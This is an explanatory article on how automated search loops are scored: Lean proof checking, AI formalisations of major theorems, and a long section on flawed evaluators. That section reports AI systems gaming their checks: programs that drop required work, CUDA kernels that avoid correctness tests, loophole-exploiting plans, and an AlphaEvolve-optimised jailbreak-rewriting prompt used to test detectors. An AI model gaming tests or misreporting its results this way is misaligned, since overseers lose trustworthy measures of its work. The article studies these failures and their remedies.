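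Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. If the author forgot the word "positive", the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a search for its proof would run forever. Accidentally requiring n to be both above and below 2 would make the statement true but empty, because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. Lean's conventions cause subtler mistakes. In its whole numbers from zero upwards, 2 − 3 equals 0, and so does any number divided by 0.

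Someone therefore has to read the statement carefully, even if nobody reads the proof.

### Why a bare verdict guides a search so little

Lean rejects a long proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. An evolutionary loop that used only these verdicts would have no basis for choosing one failed proof over another as a parent. A failed proof also doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

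Building a proof one step at a time gives the loop more feedback, because Lean rejects illegal steps at once and shows what remains to be proved after each legal one. Suppose a = 2m and b = 2n, and the model must prove that a + b is even, which means finding a k with a + b = 2k. If the model proposes k = m + n, the remaining goal is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and a built-in procedure finishes the proof. A legal step can still lead to a dead end. If the model proposes k = m, Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal is 2m + 2n = 2m, which is false unless n is 0.

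For larger proofs, a model can split a theorem into, say, five smaller statements, use placeholders for their proofs, and have Lean confirm that together they imply the theorem. The loop can then work on each statement separately and keep every proof it finds, as it would keep separate improvements to a program. The hard part becomes choosing the statements, since one of them may be false or as hard to prove as the original theorem.

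### AlphaProof learns its own partial credit

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is based on AlphaZero, the company's program for chess and Go. Its model proposes next steps and learns to estimate how many more steps an unfinished proof will need. A tree search runs the proposed steps in Lean, drops those that fail and concentrates on the most promising branches. When a step splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the hardest part determines how promising the step looks.

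AlphaProof learned to make these estimates through practice. Another language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. It then trained on its successful attempts to propose better steps and make better estimates. A mistranslated problem does little harm in training, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on, though it would matter a great deal in a contest.

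For the hardest problems, where practice on other problems may not be enough, a language model writes many variants of the target, such as special cases or related statements that may be easier. AlphaProof trains on these variants while it continues to attempt the original. Because some of the variants are easy enough to prove, AlphaProof, unlike TTT-Discover, can learn from yes-or-no verdicts during the search.

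The team tested the system on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored at silver-medal level, one point short of gold (Google DeepMind, 2024). Some solutions took minutes and others up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

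Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard, as Georgiev and colleagues note. It writes its proofs in ordinary language, so a model could reach that level without a proof checker.

### The Kakeya pipeline

Georgiev and colleagues combined graded scores with exact proof on the finite field Kakeya problem, where the aim is to find a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. In the three-by-three grid used for cap sets, lines run in four directions, and the smallest set that contains a line in each has seven of the nine points. The general problem is to find such small sets in larger grids and in more dimensions.

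AlphaEvolve needed only a program to test each set and count its points, and it found a general construction. It was scored on a limited number of grid sizes, so the construction could still have failed on others. The researchers gave the construction to Deep Think, which proved that it always works and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof then translated the whole proof into Lean.

A graded score guided the search for the construction, and the system already had a proof to translate by the time it used Lean. This approach avoids much of the problem of missing partial credit, but it works only when a general result begins with examples that a program can score.

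### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents at Anthropic, running a version of its model Claude, wrote the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer could check. They worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

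The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. The platform organized the work as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could split any statement into smaller ones, and others could look up which pieces were still open. The agents therefore got almost 30,000 intermediate verdicts instead of a single verdict on the whole proof.

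People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other mathematics. During the run, they occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement; one message read "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents followed a published account of Wiles's argument. They wrote and proved the intermediate statements, reviewed each other's statements, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects.

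The excerpts in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* show that the number of finished pieces was a poor measure of progress. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof depended on a theorem expected to take months. Another step was estimated to take weeks but took two hours and 16 minutes, largely because an agent had already written the hard part for another purpose. Two of the deepest parts of the argument remained open until the minute the whole theorem was finished.

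The agents could not learn from Lean that a statement was false, so they usually checked each one before trying to prove it. But on the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have calculated. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started on a proof. Without that second review, the agents might have spent a long time trying to prove the lemma.

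Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, on the assumption that the statements it relied on were true, so Anthropic's staff recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as one project. An independently written kernel also accepted the proof, and another program confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version written using only Mathlib's definitions. Mistakes in the agents' own definitions therefore could not have weakened the final statement, and readers need to understand only that one line to know what the 13 million lines prove.

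Several of the intermediate theorems are named after famous results by Ribet, Mazur and others but cover only the special cases that this proof required. The project's documentation warns against citing them as proofs of the general theorems.

Anthropic repeated the work in November with a newer model and much less supporting software. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one agent led 999 helpers, with no researcher directing them. The agents shared code through Git, a standard tool for combining programmers' work, and kept tasks and notes in an ordinary database. A grader checked their submissions. They finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, used a third of the tokens, and produced a proof one-seventh as long.

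The two runs are hard to compare because the second team began with more. It received a list of 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements used and 47 lemmas from the first proof. By listing the milestones in advance, people had in effect supplied the partial credit. Even so, the second model organised a much larger team without Prove2Me, the platform that had rescued the first run, so the model itself could now supply some of what the platform had contributed.

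Neither run discovered a new route to the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem by hand, called the first result extraordinary. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing from it about mathematics itself, only about what formalisation can now do.

### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

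Trying to formalise a human proof can also show that it is wrong. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The proof that mathematicians' list of these pieces is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines, which the company's engineers and mathematicians produced in 24 days by directing dozens of agents.

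The staff were more involved than in the Fermat project. They gave the agents an initial blueprint, which has 108 milestones and draws on 139 papers and books. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was further divided into about 380 tasks.

Most of the errors found were small, such as misprints or missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 more serious departures from the published record, the worst in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 argument fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true. The Axiom team consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, specialists in the classification, and repaired the argument with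 a new theorem that builds on Solomon's 1976 work.

Lean would have rejected Walter's argument no matter how many attempts the agents sampled. Someone had to work out that the argument itself was flawed, not the agents' translation of it, and then prove the same conclusion another way. That took new mathematics, although much less than the original classification had needed, and human experts helped to provide it.

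The formal statement is also harder for readers to check than Fermat's, because it has to define every group on the list, including 16 infinite families constructed from finite number systems and 26 exceptional groups that fit no family. An error in one of these definitions could change what the theorem means without making Lean reject the proof.

### Discoveries checked afterwards

Two of the best-known mathematical results of 2026 were disproofs, and in both cases the recorded checks came after the discovery. One disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected this number to grow only slightly faster than n. A program can count the pairs in any one arrangement, but refuting the conjecture requires ever larger arrangements and a proof of how quickly the count grows. The Decoder reported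 in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had produced such a proof and that nine outside mathematicians had verified it. We can't tell from their verification whether the model used a proof checker while it worked.

The other result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and this one is easy to check. In three dimensions, the conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn three numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two very close points to the same place. The conjecture held that it could not send two distant points to the same place either.

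Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of its three polynomials is

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

This polynomial is 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. Each of the other two polynomials also has the same value at both points. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found the map with Claude Fable 5 and posted it online during the World Cup final in July. Others had verified it by the next morning in London, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

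Tao thinks a search loop would have been very unlikely to find the map by brute force, even though the map is easy to check. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three polynomials, if these are general polynomials of the same degree in three variables. A loop could give partial credit for each term that cancels, but a map with only a few terms left may be far from one with none.

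The public record does not show how Fable found the counterexample. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in September that this was "not at all clear" (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). He then showed how one could reach a counterexample with elementary mathematics, and others had already explained the map geometrically. The model may have calculated determinants as it worked. Those calculations could have confirmed a good idea, but the model would almost certainly have needed the idea first.

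Anthropic does describe checkers as part of the search for some of its other results. Claude wrote many recent proofs in Lean and in ordinary mathematics at the same time, and it seems to test its hypotheses with the partial formal proofs, much as it might with a numerical simulation. A checker used this way can catch a mistaken lemma before the model builds on it.

### Elliptic curves and the limits of checking examples

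A reliable check and a useful score don't guarantee a general answer, as elliptic curves show. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions. A line through two solutions usually meets the curve at a third solution, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, leaving aside a finite set of special ones.

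A mathematician can prove that an elliptic curve has rank at least 32 by listing 32 independent rational solutions to its equation. A computer checks that they satisfy the equation and calculates a determinant to show that they are independent. The search also has a form of partial credit, because curves with unusually high solution counts modulo many small primes tend to have high rank. Software can therefore discard most candidates before anyone looks for rational solutions.

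Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record rank of a curve from at least 29 to at least 32 since August (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether the rank can grow without limit, and neither finding a curve of rank 33 nor failing to find one would settle that question.

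## Flawed evaluators: what a search finds when the score can be cheated

In one task, Oved and colleagues asked evolutionary systems to write a program that orders database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. The evaluator supplied three batches of 100 transactions and scored each program as 1,000,000/(1 + T), where T was the time the schedules took. It checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that all 100 appeared. AdaEvolve, an open-source system, produced a program that scheduled one transaction from each batch and dropped the other 99. Its T was 46, compared with 227 for the best program that scheduled everything, and its score of 21,277 was about four times the highest earlier score.

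This program is an evaluator exploit, or reward hack, meaning it scores well without doing what the evaluator's author wanted. Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it, so a researcher who made just three of those runs would have had an 85% chance of missing it. Search pressure, or how strongly a loop selects for a high score, grows with the number of candidates tried, so a larger search is more likely to find any flaw in the evaluator.

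The flaw also distorted the comparison between systems. With 40 runs each, AdaEvolve ranked first, and OpenEvolve came second with a program that dropped about 45 transactions from one batch. EvoX came last with 4,386, although its best program was the only one of the three systems' best programs that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve also had the highest average score per run, 4,766, but this too depended on the exploit. If its two cheating runs each scored about 21,277, its average without them would be about 3,900, below those of the other two systems. Oved and colleagues left the flaw in place to keep their scores comparable with earlier work. Checking that every schedule contains all 100 transactions would remove the flaw.

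### Exploits in mathematics, safety research and graphics code

People who build learning systems have faced this problem for decades. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to a 2020 collection about evolutionary computing, collects 26 cases of unexpected solutions from across machine learning. Search loops built on language models have since produced more cases.

AlphaEvolve found loopholes in some of the mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave it. One kind arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at selected points. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by testing it at every multiple of 0.001. The function −sin²(1000πx) would pass because it equals 0 at each of these points, even though it is negative everywhere else.

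*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a different kind of loophole. To test detectors they were developing for requests that ask Google's Gemini models to help with cyberattacks, the researchers had AlphaEvolve improve a prompt that rewrites harmful requests to evade detection. In early runs, some rewritten requests were so long that they crashed the server running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so the loop favoured prompts that caused crashes. The researchers then counted missing responses as failures and also required another model to judge the response harmful. Under that stricter definition, AlphaEvolve raised the success rate from 20% to 26%.

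The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a search loop that Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It writes kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors, and the company claimed they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined some of the kernels and the speed-ups did not hold up. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had sometimes avoided the correctness check. Sakana said it had strengthened both the check and the timing code.

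Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a kernel can pass a correctness test without computing anything. The evaluator first runs a reference program, which leaves the correct answer in the processor's memory. If the new kernel is given the same block of memory for its output and does nothing, the evaluator reads the reference program's answer and marks the kernel correct. Overwriting the memory between the two runs would prevent this.

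Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that many of the tasks were also flawed. On 200 KernelBench tasks, kernels from an improved loop averaged 3.13 times the speed of PyTorch, but only 1.49 times once the researchers excluded the flawed tasks, which made up more than 40% of the total.

Some of the excluded speed-ups came from kernels that gave correct answers. In one task, the reference program multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all 0 except along the diagonal, and carried out all the multiplications by zero. The new kernel skipped these and ran 51 times as fast, so the score mainly measured how inefficient the reference was. In another task, the final steps of the calculation gave the same result whatever the input. A kernel that just returned this constant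 ran 124 times as fast. The evaluator was right to accept both outputs, but a fast kernel for either task is of little use.

Lange and colleagues replaced the old tests with a stricter set that varies the inputs and starting values and measures time in several ways. On these new tasks, their loop's best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

### Why more samples do not fix a faulty check

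Suppose 1% of a model's candidates are correct, and the evaluator accepts all of these but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones pass, so about half of what passes is wrong. Out of a million, 10,000 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones pass, and the proportion is the same. In general, if a share p of the candidates is correct and the evaluator accepts a share f of the wrong ones, then

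share of accepted candidates that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. The model's competence does, through p:

| Correct candidates (p) | Accepted ones that are correct, if f = 1% | Accepted ones that are correct, if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

A model with a tiny probability p of answering correctly on each attempt can still succeed by trying often enough, provided the evaluator is perfect. But when the evaluator sometimes accepts wrong answers, p also affects how likely an accepted answer is to be correct, which limits a weak model's accuracy no matter how many attempts it makes.

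Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how imperfect tests limit the accuracy a model can reach by resampling in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They had models write solutions to short Python exercises until one passed the standard tests, then checked the passing programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker a model was in single attempts, the more often its passing programs failed the larger set. They concluded that no amount of resampling would bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. This conclusion depends on the tests as well as the models, since a more thorough test suite would accept fewer wrong programs and raise the limit.

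They also found that when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts can be below ten. The formula may explain why. Suppose f is 1% and a test set mixes easy problems, where p is 50%, with hard ones, where p is 0.1%. Ten attempts at an easy problem almost always produce an accepted answer, and 99% of those answers are correct. Ten attempts at a hard problem produce one only about 10% of the time. A thousand attempts nearly always do, but the accepted answer still has only a 9% chance of being correct. After the first few attempts, further sampling mostly replaces blanks with wrong answers.

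An evaluator that rejects good candidates makes a search more likely to settle on an exploit, because fewer honest candidates score well. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, includes nine problems with ambiguous statements. In some of them, the tests accept only one arbitrary choice among several valid answers, so an honest program has little chance of passing. Models cheated at much higher rates on the ambiguous problems than on the others.

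The value of f depends on which wrong candidates the model tends to write, as well as on the evaluator. An evolutionary loop can raise f during a run. Once an exploit has the highest score, the loop gives it back to the model as an example to improve, and many later candidates use the same exploit.

### When the highest score is the luckiest

Graded scores can mislead a search even without a loophole, because most measurements contain some random error. Such errors probably inflated the scores of the automatically designed scaffolds for competition mathematics. The effect grows with the size of the search. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score among 100 equally good candidates is on average about 2.5 points too high, and among a million about 4.9 points. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse, because the option with the highest estimate tends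 to be overestimated even if the estimates are right on average.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design detectors called probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The same design can do better or worse depending on the random numbers that training starts from, so over about 2,500 designs the loop partly selected for luck. Error on new test data fell less than expected from the scores inside the loop.

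A separate experiment in the same paper shows how much luck can matter. The researchers trained ten kinds of probe from 100 random starting points each and, for each kind, chose the version with the lowest error on a validation set. On average, the chosen version's error rate on the test data was 0.008 lower than a typical version's. Choosing the version with the lowest test error would have reduced the rate by about 0.021, although some of that reduction is also luck.

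Ordinary noise in the scores makes the winning candidate look better than it is, but it doesn't make a larger search harmful. If true quality and measurement error follow bell curves of equal width, half of the winner's lead over the average is real, however many candidates the loop tries. So the winner's true quality keeps rising as the search grows, at half the rate of its score.

Exploits behave differently because a single scoring error can be enormous. If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a huge score regardless of its quality, a search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of choosing such a candidate, while a search of 100,000 is almost certain to. As the search grows, its results improve at first and then get much worse.

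Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a smoother version of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Collecting human opinions on every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them as evaluators. For each prompt, a language model wrote n answers, a small reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the large reward model gave that answer its "true" score.

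The researchers measured search pressure by how far this selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. For the best of n answers, the distance is

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The gain in true quality then followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gain is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 150, 0.81 for the best of 10,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so nobody could tell from that score alone that the answers had started to get worse.

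Larger reward models, and ones with more training data, gave better true scores. Because d grows so slowly with n, plain sampling needs very many answers to go far past the peak. A loop that builds on its winners, or trains on them, can probably go that far with fewer.

### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is to keep some tests out of the loop. Private contest tests showed that some evolutionary coding systems had overfitted to the public ones, and Kramár and colleagues routinely made such comparisons. After a small AlphaEvolve run, they checked measures that the loop was not optimising and worked out why these lagged behind the score before starting a longer run. They also trained each design several times before scoring it, to reduce noise. The final probe had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for AlphaEvolve's starting design, so a good part of the improvement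 was real.

Held-out tests can't reveal a flaw that they share with the original evaluator. If Oved and colleagues had held out a thousand extra batches of transactions but scored them with the same code, the program that scheduled one transaction per batch would have passed every time.

Exact arithmetic can remove a whole class of exploits. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, suppose the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth, to allow for rounding. A program could then enlarge every circle's radius by half a millionth and add 0.000013 to the total. That is more than a thousand times the margin of the record that hill sampling set on this problem. The evaluator can avoid the issue by treating the stored coordinates as exact fractions and testing whether

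(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

for each pair of circles, which requires no rounding. AlphaEvolve's evaluator for matrix multiplication also accepted only exact results.

A condition that must hold at infinitely many points needs an extra argument, because the evaluator can test only finitely many of them. If it tests points a distance h apart, every point between them is within h/2 of a tested one. If the function's value also changes by at most L per unit of distance, and is at least Lh/2 at every tested point, it can't be negative between them. Requiring this margin excludes the sine function described earlier, but it also rejects some valid functions that come very close to zero.

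A reviewer can catch exploits that nobody thought to rule out. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on the 26-circle packing problem. After the evaluator scored a program, a second agent read the code and decided whether it solved the problem or cheated. Under two versions of the set-up, the reviewer rejected 7.8% and 16.6% of the programs by GPT-5.2-Codex, but none by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without a reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex's runs recorded scores above 10 billion, while the best real packings score about 2.636.

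Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but the evidence is thin because they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per condition. The reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the smaller of the two models, so it may have missed subtle exploits by the same model. However, that model's unreviewed runs contained no absurd scores either.

The reviewer also did not improve the final result. The unreviewed runs reached 2.63599 after the researchers discarded every score above 3, and the reviewed runs reached 2.63599 under one version of the set-up and 2.63110 under the other. The limit of 3 is easy to justify because the circles' areas can't add up to more than the area of the square, so the radii of 26 circles can't total more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. But the limit catches only gross cheating and would let through an exploit that scored 2.64.

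Reviewers also make mistakes. Lange and colleagues built three model-based reviewers to spot faulty kernels before testing them on real hardware. They were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, on only 30 kernels each. In the earlier example, where half of the accepted candidates were wrong, a reviewer that judged 80% of both good and bad candidates correctly would raise the share of correct ones to 80%, provided its errors were unrelated to those of the original tests. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a reviewer that queries GPT-5 several times and takes the majority verdict. Voting reduces random mistakes but not those the model makes every time.

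A loop can also end up searching for the reviewer's mistakes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how another group screened Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each task, a model examined the fastest kernel that had passed the tests. If it judged that the kernel was cheating, the group moved on to the next fastest until the model accepted one. If such a model missed one exploit in ten, and 20 exploits were faster than the best legitimate kernel, the chance that at least one would get through is 88%.

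### Repairs that end and repairs that do not

People usually respond to a new exploit by repairing the evaluator and running the loop again. A repair can be final if someone can state completely what counts as success. For instance, a schedule must contain all 100 transactions, and a cap set must contain no line. Once the evaluator checks every such condition exactly, a high score reflects what the evaluator was meant to reward, and a bigger search can only help.

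Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 32 of them based on real regulations from before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model wrote plans to score as highly as possible under the rules, and reinforcement learning trained it on the results. In a simulation of airline ticketing, one plan used nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list, including buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at a stopover.

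Each time a plan exploited a loophole, software added a rule against it. This process ran for 100 rounds in five of the systems. The highest scores came early, but the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. Many of the added rules banned the visible form of an exploit but not its underlying mechanism, so the model could reuse the mechanism in more compliant language. When the researchers asked the model to assess its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

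This was a harder test than most search loops face because the rules were in ordinary language, other language models did the scoring, and training applied more pressure than sampling alone. Sampling from the model without this training still recovered 54% of the historical loopholes, compared with 61% for the trained model.

Most software falls between these cases. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, so extra tests can lower f, but only a proof can bring it to zero. How low f must be depends on how often the model writes a correct candidate. If one candidate in a million is correct, and 99% of accepted candidates must be correct, the evaluator can accept no more than about one in 100 million wrong candidates. The further a loop goes beyond what its model can do alone, the stricter the evaluator has to be. A stronger model writes correct candidates more often, so its evaluator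 can be less strict, but it may also be better at finding exploits.

When a score is learned from human preferences, better data can move the peak that Gao and colleagues measured, but a strong enough search can still go past it. A loop could stop at the peak, but finding it requires measuring the true quality of at least some answers.

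## Language models that judge their own answers

Many useful questions have no test suite or proof checker, so a search loop for them needs some other evaluator. The most readily available one is the model that wrote the answers. This could work if judging an answer is easier than producing one, as it is for packing circles into a square. But a model may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake.

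### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers to puzzles that ordinary software can also check. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names for the actions and objects.

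GPT-4 proposed a solution to each problem, and a separate prompt asked it to judge and criticise that solution. If it approved, the loop stopped. Otherwise the next prompt contained every earlier attempt and criticism, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced the GPT-4 critic with a program that always judged correctly and pointed out the first error. In a final version, the program only accepted or rejected, and GPT-4 saw the original prompt each time. With 100 problems of each kind, the shares solved were:

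| | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | 15 attempts, no feedback, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted about 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones. In graph colouring, it rejected 96% of correct solutions. Its judgments there were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted (17%) were correct, so picking at random from the whole test set, where 24% were correct, would have worked better.

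The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. When tested as a judge, GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct expressions and only 10% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 5% of its own attempts were correct, about 29% of the ones it accepted would be correct, yet the loop solved only 3% of the problems. GPT-4's later attempts, written after a growing list of failures and unreliable criticism, may have been worse than its first ones. It may also have judged its own expressions less accurately than the ones in the test.

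Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from letting the model guess many times and checking its answers with a sound verifier, and that the detail of the feedback matters little. Blocksworld looks like an exception, since accuracy was 60% when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) bases a general design on findings like these. In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes plans and translates them into the notation the checking software needs. Programs called hard critics check each plan for correctness, for example whether every step is possible and the cost stays within budget. Soft critics, which can be language models, comment on matters such as style. A controller combines the criticisms into the next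 prompt, and the loop stops when every hard critic accepts the plan. People help write the critics' rules once for each kind of problem but don't correct individual plans.

With a plan-checking program as the critic, this approach solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of a set of delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, for which the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best prompting methods had solved 0.7% of problems with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the critics raised the success rate about sixfold.

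All these results come from models of 2023 and early 2024. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models retrieve approximate answers rather than reason, so there is no particular reason to expect checking to be easier for them than solving. Their broader claim, that language models cannot verify their own work, is too strong for later models.

### Measuring the gain from self-judgement

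The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it as the improvement that comes from reweighting a model's answers by its own judgements:

gap = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f),

where f is the generator, g is the judge and J is the average score. For self-judgement, f and g are the same model.

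The simplest way to reweight is to keep only the answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and the model, acting as judge, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of 24 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero.

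Song and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, although they could solve some of the problems. A model that already gets 99% right can gain at most one point, so the researchers also divided the gain by the room left for improvement. With some ways of judging, such as asking for a written explanation and a score out of ten, this relative gain grew steadily with the amount of computation used in training. They also paired different models as generator and judge. The gain was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger generator, probably because a stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

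A model may gain nothing from judging its own answers, even when the task is easy to check in principle. A short program can check a four-by-four sudoku, but the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 did not benefit from judging its own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% of the puzzles on average, and filtering by its own judgements raised this to about 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to check the solutions, perhaps because they had seen far less sudoku checking than mathematics checking in training.

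### Why facts are different

On trivia questions, having models judge their own answers made almost no difference. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and using its own judgements changed that by less than one point. A model needs to know the year of a battle both to answer when it took place and to tell whether a proposed year is right. But it can check the rows and columns of a proposed sudoku solution even if it could not have found that solution.

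Later work suggests that judging facts can be somewhat easier than recalling them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. In most cases, the difference between recognition and recall shrank as training continued.

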